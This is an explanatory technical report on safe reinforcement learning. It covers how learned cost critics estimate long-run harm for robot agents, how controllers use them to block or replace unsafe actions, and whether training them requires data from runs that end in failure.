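# Learned cost critics for intervening in unsafe reinforcement-learning behaviour, and why they need data from unsafe trajectories

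## Safe exploration and the claim about cost critics

In reinforcement learning, a computer program, called an agent, learns to make a series of decisions by trial and error. It receives a numerical reward after each action and adjusts its behaviour to maximise the total. Researchers have used these methods to play Go and to control robots. Errors do almost no harm in a simulator, but on a physical machine they can break the machine or hurt someone. Safe reinforcement learning is the branch of the field that tries to limit such errors.

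One tool from that branch is the cost critic, a neural network that estimates how much harm will follow over the long run if the agent takes a given action in a given situation. A controller can check this estimate before each action and intervene by refusing or replacing the action if it looks too dangerous.

A cost critic learns from recorded experience, so the agent may have to cause accidents before the critic can help prevent them. Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig (2022) raised this objection to cost critics in *Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions* and proposed a method that, they argue, needs less data.

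### A robot that has to cross a room

Suppose a legged robot must walk to a mark on the far side of a room without falling over. Its state is its situation at one moment, described by its joint positions and speeds, the tilt of its torso and its distance to the mark. An action is the set of motor commands for the next fraction of a second. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, usually a neural network with some randomness in its output. After each action, the environment returns a new state and a reward, such as a small positive number for every centimetre of progress and a bonus for reaching the mark. The state, action, reward and next state make up one transition, and the full sequence of transitions from start to end is a trajectory.

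The agent's aim is a high return, which is the sum of its rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, and at $\gamma = 0$ only the next reward matters. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, uses the example of $\gamma = 0.99$, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. This gives the agent a mild incentive to reach the reward sooner.

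A value function gives the return that the agent can expect from a state if it keeps following its current policy. For choosing between actions a slightly different quantity is more useful, the Q function $Q(s,a)$, which is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on. Nobody hands the agent this function. It has to estimate it, and the standard way is to correct the estimate a little after every transition:

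$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\eta)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,a) + \eta\,\big(r + \gamma\,Q_{\text{old}}(s',a')\big)$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, $a'$ is the next action and $\eta$ is a step size between 0 and 1. The update moves the old estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state and action. In many systems, one network (the actor) is the policy and another (the critic) learns the value estimate.

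The same overview traces a close relative of this rule in a toy world of three cells in a row, with a reward of 1 just beyond the last cell, a discount factor of 0.9 and all estimates starting at zero. The estimates stay at zero until the agent first reaches the reward, when the estimate for the last cell rises to 1. On the next run the middle cell's estimate rises to 0.9, and on the run after that the first cell's rises to 0.81. If the reward were replaced by the cost of a fall, a cost critic's estimates would likewise stay at zero until the agent had fallen once.

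Critics usually train on random batches drawn from a replay buffer of past transitions, so a single transition can contribute to many updates. This reuse gets more out of the data, but nonlinear approximators such as neural networks often still need a great deal of it to fit well, as *Reinforcement Learning* notes.

### Costs and limits

In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei propose giving the robot a reward for the task and a separate cost for harm, instead of subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever it falls. They give two reasons. First, the designer can't tell in advance which penalty corresponds to which level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the robot learns to accept falls, and if it is too large, the robot may learn nothing, because it can avoid falling by standing still. Second, even a penalty that eventually produces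 a careful robot doesn't enforce a limit on falls during training.

The formal version is the constrained Markov decision process, which Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, trace to work by Eitan Altman in 1999. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action (which the agent usually does not know), a reward function $r$, one or more cost functions $c$, and a discount factor. The problem is then

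$$\max_\pi \; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d,$$

where $J_r(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$, $J_c(\pi)$ is the same kind of sum with costs in place of rewards, and $d$ is a limit that a person chooses. This is still the working formulation: *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out to maximise expected reward while expected cost stays below a threshold, under dynamics the agent does not know.

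The cost signal is the number that the environment returns to mark harm. It is often just 1 for failure and 0 for everything else. *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that it can also be a continuous function of the distance to the constraint boundary. Such a graded signal carries much more information. A 0/1 signal is zero both when the robot stands upright and when it is tottering one step before it hits the floor. A signal that tracks the tilt of the torso distinguishes those two states before the robot falls.

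The limit $d$ is easiest to interpret when each run ends at the first fall and costs are not discounted. The total cost of a run is then 1 if there is a fall and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is the probability of a fall, and $d = 0.05$ permits an average of one fall in twenty runs. Discounting makes $d$ harder to interpret, because at $\gamma = 0.99$ a fall 100 steps ahead adds only about 0.37 to the total cost.

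A limit on average cost is also lenient. In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) object that it treats infrequent severe harm as equal to frequent mild harm. This is wrong for some hazards. Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of torque limits on a robot's motors, which must hold at every step because exceeding them once can ruin the hardware. They add that such hard constraints are difficult for a learning agent and that engineers often enforce them with an external safety filter. A controller that consults a cost critic before each action is such a filter, and its reliability depends on the accuracy of the critic's estimates.

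Even with constraints, somebody still has to define harm by writing a cost function. Ray and colleagues report the criticism that this only moves the problem of specifying good behaviour from the reward function to the cost function. They reply that people can teach a cost function by the same methods they use to teach a reward function, and that a cost function probably transfers better between tasks, since a rule against striking people applies whatever the robot is building.

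### Safe at the end, or safe all along

A common way to solve a constrained problem is to put a price on cost. The agent maximises $r - \lambda c$, and the training procedure raises the price $\lambda$ when expected cost exceeds the limit and lowers it when there is slack. With luck the policy settles at the limit. But the price goes up *because* the agent has been exceeding the limit, so the method corrects violations after the fact. (A violation, for the robot, is one entry into an unsafe state in the real environment, that is, one actual fall.)

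Safety during training is separate from the safety of the final policy. Suppose two robots both walk perfectly after a thousand practice runs, but one fell four hundred times during those runs and the other fell four times. A test of only the finished policies would rate them equally. *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) observes that traditional reinforcement learning does more or less this, judging the policy at the end and overlooking its quality during learning. This is harmless in an accurate simulator, but much less so when the agent must learn in the real world.

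Safe exploration is the problem of keeping an agent safe while it is still learning. The announcement of OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated test environments, gives the example of a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having to experience them. This is difficult because the agent often starts with no knowledge of its surroundings and has to explore to find out what is safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) still described safety during training as an open problem, although many algorithms produce a policy that is safe once training is over.

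The two kinds of safety call for different measurements. For the finished policy, Ray and colleagues record the average return and the average cost per run. For training they record the cost rate, meaning all the cost that the agent ever incurred divided by the number of steps it took. Their results show how far the measures can diverge. Across 18 simulated environments, a standard algorithm with an adjustable price on cost ended with policies whose excess over the cost limit was, on average, 2.6% of the excess of the same algorithm without constraints. Its cost rate over the whole of training was 24.5% of the unconstrained figure. The two percentages do not measure quite the same thing, since the cost rate includes cost that the limit allows. Still, the final policies alone would give little hint of that quarter. (The constrained agents also earned only 24% of the unconstrained return, so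 caution was expensive.)

Anderson and colleagues build the requirement into their definition. They treat learning as a sequence of policies $\pi_0, \pi_1, \dots, \pi_N$. The last one should earn the highest return, and every policy from $\pi_1$ onwards should satisfy

$$P(\text{state is unsafe}) < \delta,$$

where the probability runs over the states that the policy visits and $\delta$ is a small bound. Two details matter for what follows. The bound applies to states and not to whole runs, so it has to be very small to mean much: a robot that walks for a thousand steps and then falls, every single time, spends only about 0.1% of its steps in an unsafe state. The other detail is that $\pi_0$ is exempt. They assume that nothing is known about the environment beforehand, so no method could promise anything about the first policy, theirs included.

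### The claim and what it contains

The paper appeared at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2023. Its method checks each proposed action by symbolic reasoning over a one-step model, a learned predictor of the next state from the current state and action. In discussing earlier work, Anderson and colleagues describe systems that use a neural model of long-term cost to intervene in unsafe behaviour. They write that because neural networks need so much data to train accurately, these systems suffer from "a need to collect data in several unsafe trajectories", meaning recorded runs that each contain at least one violation. They describe their own symbolic approach as more data-efficient, citing their experiments, in which it incurred fewer violations on average.

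They cite three examples. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, train a critic to give deliberately cautious estimates and aim to bound the probability of failure at every stage of training. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021), in *WCSAC*, constrain the average cost over the worst outcomes rather than over all outcomes. The third is *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Yu, Ma and colleagues.

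The introduction of the same paper makes a milder claim, that neural predictors of safety "can require numerous potentially-unsafe environment interactions". "Can require" is weaker than "need", and an interaction that might have gone wrong is a much weaker requirement than a run that did go wrong. The stronger claim is the one worth testing, and it combines three questions that could have different answers.

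There is a good argument that a cost critic needs some failures to learn from. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, reason that a model-free agent, one that learns without a predictive model of its environment, will not avoid a catastrophic action until it has tried that action or a similar one. This assumes that the agent has no prior knowledge. If a person, a simulator or an older dataset can supply examples of danger, the agent may not have to fail itself. Because the argument allows for similar actions, a near-failure might also be enough, at least where the cost signal is graded.

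"Several" doesn't specify how many unsafe trajectories the critic needs, and the reason given for it is weaker than it seems. Neural networks do need a lot of data, but most of that data could come from uneventful walking. A buffer might hold a hundred thousand transitions and three falls. Whether three are enough depends on how the critic learns from rare events, how often it can reuse them, and probably also on which falls they are. Eckel and colleagues compare two runs with similar total cost, one with up to eight unsafe steps in a row and the other with at most three. They argue that the second run, which keeps to the edge of the unsafe region, teaches the critic more about where the boundary lies. If so, a few failures near the boundary could be more useful than many deep inside the unsafe region.

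The symbolic alternative plausibly needs fewer unsafe trajectories than a cost critic, because checking the next several steps requires only enough data to learn what happens in one. But a count of violations during training is only indirect evidence of this. An agent may fall less often because its safety mechanism needed fewer falls to learn from, or because the trained mechanism blocks more dangerous actions, and the count doesn't distinguish between these explanations. The symbolic method also starts with an explicit description of which states are safe, while a cost critic has to learn this from the cost signal. A lower count may therefore be due as much to that extra information as to the symbolic reasoning.

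## What a cost critic estimates and how it is trained

It's easy to see that a robot has fallen, but hard to list every combination of posture, speed and footing that leads to a fall. In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) therefore ask the designer only for an indicator $I(s)$, which is 1 if state $s$ is a failure and 0 otherwise. A neural network then learns from experience which actions lead to failure. They call this network a safety critic, which in this report's terms is a cost critic with a 0/1 cost signal.

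### The recursion and the loss

The network takes a state and an action and returns an estimate of the discounted probability that the agent will fail. It is a Q function with failures in place of rewards, apart from one extra factor:

$$Q(s,a) = I(s) + \big(1 - I(s)\big)\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s',a')\big]$$

If $s$ is a failure, the first term is 1 and the second is 0, so the value is 1 whatever happens afterwards. This fits the experiments, where every run ends at the first failure. If $s$ is not a failure, the value is $\gamma$ times the value one step later, averaged over the possible next states $s'$ and the next actions $a'$ that the policy might choose. The value always lies between 0 and 1.

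The recursion passes the failure signal back to earlier steps, as in the three-cell example. A simpler classifier that predicted only whether the next state is a failure would give the same answer for a robot standing upright and for one that has tipped past the point of recovery but hasn't yet reached the floor. By the time its answer changed, there might be no action that could help.

To train the network, the algorithm draws recorded transitions from a buffer and adjusts the network's weights $\psi$ to reduce a squared error:

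$$J(\psi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(Q_\psi(s,a) - \big(I(s) + (1-I(s))\,\gamma\,\bar{Q}(s',a')\big)\Big)^2\Big]$$

The expression in the inner brackets is the training target. If $s$ is not a failure, $\gamma$ is 0.7 and the estimate for the next state and action is 0.6, the target is 0.42. If the network currently outputs 0.1, the update raises that output. The delayed target network $\bar{Q}$ is a copy of the critic that lags behind the current one. Without the lag, every change to the weights would immediately move the target, which tends to make training unstable.

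### How far ahead the estimate reaches

The discount factor largely determines how early a warning can come. If a failure is certain to occur in $k$ steps, the estimate is $\gamma^k$, because the recursion multiplies by $\gamma$ once per step. With a threshold of 0.1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, a controller flags the failure up to 21 steps ahead, since $0.9^{21} = 0.109$ and $0.9^{22} = 0.098$. With $\gamma = 0.5$, it flags the failure only up to 3 steps ahead.

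Srinivasan and colleagues used a threshold of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.7, or 0.65 in their navigation task. By the same arithmetic, that gives 6 steps of warning before a failure that is certain to happen, or 5 in navigation. Their walking runs lasted up to 500 steps, so the warning covers only a small fraction of a full-length run.

Discounting combines how likely a failure is with how soon it would come, both in the critic's estimate and in the cost limit $d$. At $\gamma = 0.7$, a 15% chance of falling on the next step scores 0.105, which exceeds the threshold, while a fall that is certain to happen seven steps away scores only 0.082, which is below it.

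Setting $\gamma$ to 1 would make the critic estimate the plain probability, but the recursion could then have more than one solution. With $\gamma$ below 1, the recursion is a contraction, meaning that each application shrinks the gap between any two candidate estimates by at least the factor $\gamma$, so training has only one solution to settle on. At $\gamma = 1$ this property is lost. For example, setting $Q = 1$ for every state and action makes both sides of the recursion equal 1, so a critic that rates every action as unsafe satisfies the equation.

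Castellano, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator*, train a critic without discounting. It gives a yes/no answer about safety in deterministic systems. To keep the critic from labelling everything unsafe, they add states and actions that they know in advance to be safe. In a simulated pendulum task, their method had fewer failures during training than a discounted critic. The experiment is small, but it shows that a shortage of safe examples can ruin a critic too.

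### Whose future behaviour the estimate describes

The next action $a'$ in the recursion has to come from some policy, so the critic estimates whether an action is dangerous given how the agent will behave afterwards, rather than in itself. For example, stepping onto a narrow beam is very unsafe for a robot that then flails, even though it is fairly safe for one that walks carefully.

This creates a problem with old data. At the start of training, the task policy acts more or less at random, and its runs often end in a fall. Some of those runs contain careful actions followed by reckless ones, so a critic trained on all of this data learns that the careful actions lead to falls too. Srinivasan and colleagues describe this as a dilemma, because the critic needs varied data that include unsafe situations but also data from a policy that behaves like the careful one it will later supervise.

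Their solution is to train the critic on a policy that the critic itself has already filtered. If $\pi$ is the task policy and $\epsilon$ the threshold, the filtered policy is

$$\bar{\pi}(a \mid s) \propto \begin{cases} \pi(a \mid s) & \text{if } Q(s,a) \le \epsilon \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The filter removes every action whose estimated risk is above the threshold and rescales the probabilities of the rest. With the filter in place, the recorded behaviour tends to stay safe after a safe action, so the careful step onto the beam gets a low training target. The method is circular because the critic learns from data produced by a filter that depends on the critic's own estimates, and nothing guarantees that those estimates are good at the start.

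According to an appendix to the paper, the critic is too pessimistic at the beginning of training and would reject most safe actions. The implementation therefore departs from the theory by drawing the next action $a'$ in the target from the *unfiltered* policy, although it still collects the critic's training runs with the filtered one. Once the critic's estimates are reasonably accurate, this choice should bias them upwards, because the target includes actions that the filter would have blocked.

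### Pre-training, masking and fine-tuning

The method has two phases. The first, pre-training, uses an easier version of the task in a setting where failures are tolerable, such as in simulation or at low speed. The task policy learns with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that encourages wide exploration by rewarding randomness in the agent's actions as well as success. The policy's own experience goes into a large buffer. At intervals, the algorithm also runs the filtered policy for a few episodes and stores them in a separate, smaller buffer, which holds only recent behaviour and supplies the critic's training data.

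In these filtered runs, the agent picks actions whose estimated risk is just below the threshold. These actions are the most informative about where the boundary lies, because if the agent falls after one of them, the estimate was too low. Pre-training lasted 500,000 steps for the walking robot, 50,000 for navigation and a million for the robot hand. The authors also tuned the threshold and the discount factor during pre-training, since trying bad settings on the real task would be unsafe.

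Fine-tuning starts from the pre-trained policy and critic and moves to the harder target task. Before each step, the agent samples several candidate actions from the task policy, masks those that the critic scores above the threshold, and chooses among the rest, favouring those with higher probability under the task policy. If no candidate passes, it takes the one with the lowest estimated risk, whereas other systems hand control to a separately trained recovery policy. In the experiments, these last-resort actions typically steadied the robot, but it earned little further reward in that run. The policy's training objective also penalises risk, so over time it proposes fewer actions that need masking.

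The paper proves that every filtered policy during fine-tuning keeps its discounted probability of failure below $\epsilon$. The proof assumes that the critic's estimates are exact, that a safe action always exists, and that the pre-training data cover every state and action that comes up later. The last assumption means that the pre-training data must include dangerous experience.

Even where the assumptions hold, the bound is weaker than it sounds. Suppose a robot has the same chance $p$ of falling at every step. Its discounted failure probability $q$ satisfies $q = \gamma\,(p + (1-p)\,q)$, which gives

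$$q = \frac{\gamma p}{1 - \gamma(1-p)}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.7$ and $p = 0.047$, $q$ is just under 0.1, so the robot meets the bound even though it falls after about 21 steps on average. Any safety the method achieves over a 500-step run must therefore come from how it works in practice rather than from the bound.

### Results in three simulated tasks

In the navigation task, an agent with random noise in its movements had to reach a goal by crossing a narrow bridge between two lava pits or by taking a longer way round. Srinivasan and colleagues report that their agent fell into the lava in 1% of cases during fine-tuning. Agents trained with the other methods also learned to reach the goal, but not safely.

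The walking task used a simulated four-legged robot, which learned to walk at 0.3 metres per second in pre-training and then had to reach 0.4. With the cost critic, it fell about 5% of the time while learning the faster gait. It fell about three times as often when trained using soft actor-critic with the same pre-training but no cost critic. Learning was also faster and steadier with the cost critic, probably because fewer runs ended early in a fall.

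The third task was to rotate a cube in a simulated five-fingered hand. Pre-training covered quarter turns, and the target task required turns one and a half times as large. The hand dropped the cube less often with the critic than with any other method. But plain soft actor-critic rotated the cube better, and the authors concede that their agent can be overly cautious on this task.

They also tested the threshold in the navigation task. At $\epsilon = 0.05$ the agent walked around the lava, and at $\epsilon = 0.2$ it went straight across the bridge. So the threshold does control risk, at least in a setting this simple.

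These percentages cover only failures during fine-tuning, not the falls during pre-training, when the critic learned to recognise a fall. The experiments therefore support the idea that what a critic learns about danger in one task can transfer to a similar task, but they don't show that it can learn this with few failures.

### Summed cost as a target

A critic can also estimate the expected sum of all future costs, which is the quantity that a constrained Markov decision process limits. Zhang and Guo (2025), in *Safety Modulation*, use the standard form:

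$$Q^c(s,a) = c(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q^c(s',a')\big]$$

This recursion omits the factor $1 - I(s)$, so costs keep accumulating after the first violation and the value can exceed 1. The two recursions agree if every run ends at the first failure and the cost is 0/1. The next action again comes from the current policy. Ordinary Q-learning would assume the best next action, which would be wrong here because the agent chooses its actions to earn reward, not to optimise cost.

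This kind of estimate suits a limit on total cost. Zhang and Guo add the cost already incurred in the run to the critic's estimate of the remaining cost and compare the total with the limit, for example 25 violations. As the total approaches the limit, their method scales the reward down towards zero, and beyond the limit it makes the reward sharply negative. The critic shapes what the policy learns but doesn't block individual actions.

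A summed target shares the weakness that Eckel and colleagues see in limits on average cost, since rare severe harm can score the same as frequent mild harm. But it reflects both the size and the frequency of violations, and *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) counts this richer learning signal as an advantage. The same paper points out that the expected sum is zero exactly when the policy stays safe indefinitely. The weakness therefore matters only when the agent is allowed to incur some cost.

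### The worst cost along the way

For limits that must hold at every step, like those on motor torque, a sum or an average is the wrong measure. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, therefore train a critic on the worst value of a graded safety signal. Let $h(s)$ be positive when the safety condition is broken and negative when it holds, with its size measuring the distance to the limit. The value of a state under policy $\pi$ is the largest $h$ that the agent will ever meet from there, and it obeys

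$$V^\pi(s) = \max\{h(s),\, V^\pi(s')\}.$$

The worst moment from now on is either the present one or the worst future one. If $V^\pi(s)$ is zero or below, the policy stays safe forever from $s$. These states form the policy's feasible set, which is usually smaller than the set of states that are safe right now. For example, a fast car a metre from a wall hasn't hit anything yet, but its state is outside every policy's feasible set because no policy can avoid the crash.

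With a graded target of this kind, runs without any violation can still contain information about danger, provided somebody can supply a signal that tracks the approach to failure. Let $h$ be the tilt of the walking robot's torso minus the largest permitted tilt, in degrees. Suppose $h$ peaks at −18 in a calm crossing, at −1 in a near-fall, and at +2 in a run that breaks the limit. A 0/1 cost signal is zero throughout the first two runs, so it does not distinguish them. The worst-cost targets are the peak values themselves, which put the near-fall much closer to the violation than to the calm crossing.

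The idea comes from control theory, where Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis computes the states from which a system can avoid failure. The classical method solves a differential equation on a grid, and its cost grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Like the undiscounted failure probability, the worst-cost recursion is not a contraction. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, made it learnable by adding a discount:

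$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma\,\max\{h(s),\, V(s')\}$$

One can read $\gamma$ as the probability that the run continues for another step. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the solution approaches the true worst cost. Researchers checked the results against exact solutions and also learned safe sets for simulated systems with up to 18 state variables.

The discount again shortens the warning. Suppose the robot will certainly reach $h = 2$ in $k$ steps and stay there, and that $h = -10$ at every step before. The discounted value now is $-10 + 12\gamma^k$. This is positive only one step before the violation at $\gamma = 0.9$, and up to 18 steps before at $\gamma = 0.99$. Castellano and colleagues argue more generally that discounting reduces accuracy, so users have to compensate with conservative thresholds, which restrict exploration. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted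 Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) likewise objects that some discounted versions change what reachability means, and proposes an operator that preserves the boundary of the safe set.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, measured how much warning such a critic gives. They simulated a humanoid robot with 37 degrees of freedom, pushed it off balance or threw balls at it, and recorded how early the critic's value turned positive. With the discounted one-step target, the critic gave about 22% of the longest possible warning time. When they replaced the single step with the maximum of $h$ over a random stretch of the recorded run, 100 steps long on average, the figure rose to between 98% and 100%. They argue that one-step updates pass information about a failure back too slowly. The discount, which reached 0.99 by the end of training, may also account for part of the gap.

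On recordings from a real robot, the difference was smaller but still large. In the ball-throwing task, the multi-step critic gave 74% of the possible warning, compared with 14% for the one-step version. All of these critics evaluated a fixed, fully trained policy, which is easier than evaluating one that changes as it learns.

Before Yu and colleagues, most work on learned reachability took the minimum over actions in the recursion, and so produced only the safest possible policy, ignoring reward. Yu and colleagues apply the recursion to the agent's current policy instead. The agent then maximises reward subject to $V^\pi(s) \le 0$, and a separate network learns how heavily to weight that constraint in each state. In one simulated task, a quadrotor had to follow a circle that lay partly outside its permitted altitude band. The final policy tracked the circle closely inside the band and never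 left the band. In several tasks from the Safety Gym test environments, their method satisfied the constraints best among the methods they compared.

Those results are for finished policies. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their method causes more violations early in training, because it explores the boundary of the feasible set, and that it aims for safety after convergence. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, adds that learned reachability values need many samples, which is a problem when attempts are limited. Both points support Anderson and colleagues, who cite Yu's method as one of their three examples. The method is an odd example of *intervention*, though, because its critic acts on the policy through training instead of stopping an action before it happens. Yu and colleagues themselves contrast their single policy with systems that switch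 to a backup controller.

### A task value with a safety cap

Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, build the safety estimate into the task value itself. Their safety margin $g$ has the opposite sign to $h$, so positive means safe. They also train against an adversary that disturbs the agent's movements. Leaving the adversary out, the recursion is

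$$Q(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\min\{r, g\} + \gamma\min\big\{\,r + \mathbb{E}[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')],\; Y(s,a)\big\},$$

where $Y(s,a)$ is the discounted worst-case safety value of the agent's own policy. The second minimum caps the task return at the safety value. With $\gamma$ close to 1, an action that promises a return of 500 but has a safety value of −2 is worth about −2, and an agent that picks the highest value will prefer a safe action worth 50.

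This changes the critic's role, since there is no separate threshold or mask. It also handles the critic's dependence on a policy more systematically. $Y$ has to describe the policy that picks the highest $Q$, and that policy changes whenever $Q$ does. Rao and colleagues therefore update the safety critic on a faster timescale than the task value, so that it can track the changing policy. For problems with finitely many states and actions, they prove that, under further conditions, the pair converges to the best return a safe policy can achieve.

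The cap must not limit the reward when the agent is safe, so they multiply the safety margin by a large constant. At $\gamma = 0.99$, their proof shows that 101 times the largest single reward, divided by the smallest safety value that any safe policy reaches, is large enough. Constants of that size can make training numerically unstable, so in practice they set the constant by trial and error, as high as they can.

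In 11 simulated control tasks, the method's average cost per test run was at most 0.03. A separately learned safety filter was nearly as safe, with average costs of at most 0.35, but earned less reward in ten of the tasks. The proof no longer applies when neural networks are used. The method also requires a continuous safety margin and full knowledge of the state, so the designer must provide considerably more than the yes/no indicator Srinivasan and colleagues started from.

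## How the estimate triggers an intervention

Suppose the walking robot's task policy proposes a long, fast step. Before the motors receive the command, the controller gives the state and the proposed action to the cost critic, which returns an estimate of 0.25. This is above the threshold of 0.1, so the controller intervenes. If the estimate had been 0.06, the robot would have taken the step as proposed.

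To replace a rejected action, the controller can draw another one from the task policy, as in the masking scheme of Srinivasan and colleagues. It can also adjust the motor commands just enough to bring the estimate down, for example by shortening the robot's step slightly. Or it can let a different policy choose the action for this time step, perhaps one that plants both feet and waits. The robot then executes the resulting action, the environment returns the next state and the cost signal, and the algorithm stores the transition for training.

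Redrawing the action works only if the task policy gives some probability to a safe one, and a policy trained to walk fast may not do so once the robot is tipping over. Adjusting the action works only if the slope of the critic's estimate shows which direction is safer. Handing over control requires a second policy that is good at recovering from dangerous situations, which someone has to write or train.

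### Recovery RL

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, train that second policy. Their system has a task policy that learns only from reward, a recovery policy that learns only to reduce risk, and a cost critic that determines which of them acts. The critic uses the same recursion and 0/1 cost signal as that of Srinivasan and colleagues. At every step, the agent follows the composite policy

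$$a_t = \begin{cases} a_t^{\text{task}} & \text{if } Q(s_t, a_t^{\text{task}}) \le \epsilon \\ a_t^{\text{rec}} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The critic scores a state together with an action, so the recovery policy can take over before the agent takes a dangerous action. A critic that scored only states would be simpler, but it could trigger recovery only after the agent had reached a risky state.

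The recovery policy uses the critic's estimate to choose actions. In the model-free version, it is a network that outputs one action for each state, and gradient descent adjusts its weights to lower the critic's risk estimate for that action. Unlike the task policy, it gets no bonus for randomness, because it shouldn't explore widely. The model-based version learns to predict the next state, simulates many candidate action sequences of 5 to 15 steps, and looks for the one with the lowest sum of critic estimates. If the critic wrongly rates a corner of the room as safe, either version may steer towards it.

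Because the critic trains on data from the composite policy, its estimates already include the effect of the recovery policy, so a better recovery policy takes over later. Suppose the robot leans far forward and the recovery policy can right it in 19 cases out of 20. The estimate for leaning is then at most 0.05, and the controller lets the robot lean.

An intervention also creates a problem for the task policy's training. Say the task policy proposes a leap, the controller substitutes a crouch, and the robot stays upright but makes no progress. If the task policy trained on the executed transition, it would learn about crouching instead of leaping and might keep proposing leaps indefinitely. Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore relabel the transition in the task policy's buffer, storing the proposed leap with the reward and next state that followed the crouch. The task policy then learns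 that proposing a leap in this state leads to no progress. The critic and the recovery policy need accurate data about the physics, so their buffer keeps the action the robot executed. In a test without relabelling, the agent rarely completed its task.

In effect, the task policy learns in a modified environment where attempting a leap produces a crouch. If the critic and the recovery policy stopped changing after pre-training, this would be an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem, and the usual results about learning would apply. But both keep learning, so the environment keeps changing, and the method has no formal guarantee.

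### Six simulations and a surgical robot

Thananjeyan and colleagues tested the method in six simulated domains, with 10 random seeds (independent repetitions) in each. In three of them, a point moves across a plane and must not hit obstacles or walls. In a fourth, the agent sees a maze only through camera images. In the other two, a gripper has to lift a red block from among other blocks without toppling any, and in one of these another arm swings through the workspace. The physical test, which had only 3 seeds, used the da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robot with delicate, cable-driven arms. The robot had to bring its tip within 2 mm of a target without touching any obstacles, again from camera images.

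They measured the trade-off between progress and safety with one number, counted over the whole of training:

$$\frac{\text{successes} + 1}{\text{violations} + 1}$$

(Adding 1 avoids division by zero.) By this measure, Recovery RL did 2 to 20 times better than the next best method in simulation. It did 3 times better on the robot, where it was compared only with an unconstrained agent and one with an adjustable penalty on risk.

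Very different counts can give the same ratio, though. An agent with 99 successes and 1 violation scores 50, and so does one with 999 successes and 19 violations. The separate counts are more informative, and they also mostly favour Recovery RL, which usually had about as many successes as the best alternative and fewer violations. However, it succeeded less often in the task with the swinging arm. The ratio also leaves out the violations in the recorded data used to pretrain the critics, so it measures only how well a system uses a critic it already has.

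In the block tasks, only the model-based recovery policy clearly beat the other methods. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that planning compensates for errors in the critic. They also checked how often the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred:

| Task | Model-free recovery | Model-based recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 83% | 86% |
| Maze from images | 72% | 58% |
| Lifting a block | 95% | 98% |
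| Lifting a block near a swinging arm | 55% | 27% |
| Surgical robot | 0% | not run |

The other two navigation tasks had almost no violations to classify. In most of the remaining simulated tasks, when a violation occurred, the critic had usually detected the danger but the recovery policy failed to avert it. Thananjeyan and colleagues find this encouraging, because such a system could call a human supervisor when recovery is hard to learn. But the critic may have contributed to these failures, since a warning that comes too late counts as a failure of the recovery policy. By the $\gamma^k$ arithmetic, the critic with their settings flags an inevitable collision only 2 steps ahead in the maze, and 4 to 8 steps ahead in the block tasks. A human supervisor would probably need more notice.

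The pattern was reversed on the surgical robot. The recovery policy was inactive at every violation, so the critic had failed to detect the danger. The evidence is limited to three runs of one task, but this was the only test on hardware with real obstacles.

### Comparing the proposed action with a backup

A fixed threshold can increase the risk in a state that is already dangerous. Suppose the robot has stumbled, and a backup policy that tries to stand still would fall with probability 0.6. The task policy proposes a quick sidestep with an estimated risk of 0.4. With a threshold of 0.1, the controller rejects the sidestep and switches to the backup, which is more likely to fall.

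Wagener and colleagues compare the two options instead. Their algorithm, SAILR, intervenes only if

$$\bar{Q}(s,a) - \bar{Q}(s,\mu) > \eta,$$

where $\mu$ is the backup policy, $\bar{Q}$ is the estimated long-run cost of an action if the backup acts from then on, and $\eta$ is a small threshold. The difference on the left is the advantage, in this case the extra risk of the proposed action over the backup's. The sidestep has an advantage of −0.2, so it goes ahead. The rule can also be stricter than a fixed threshold. In a calm state where the backup's risk is 0.01, an action with a risk of 0.09 would pass a fixed threshold of 0.1, but its advantage of 0.08 exceeds an $\eta$ of 0.05.

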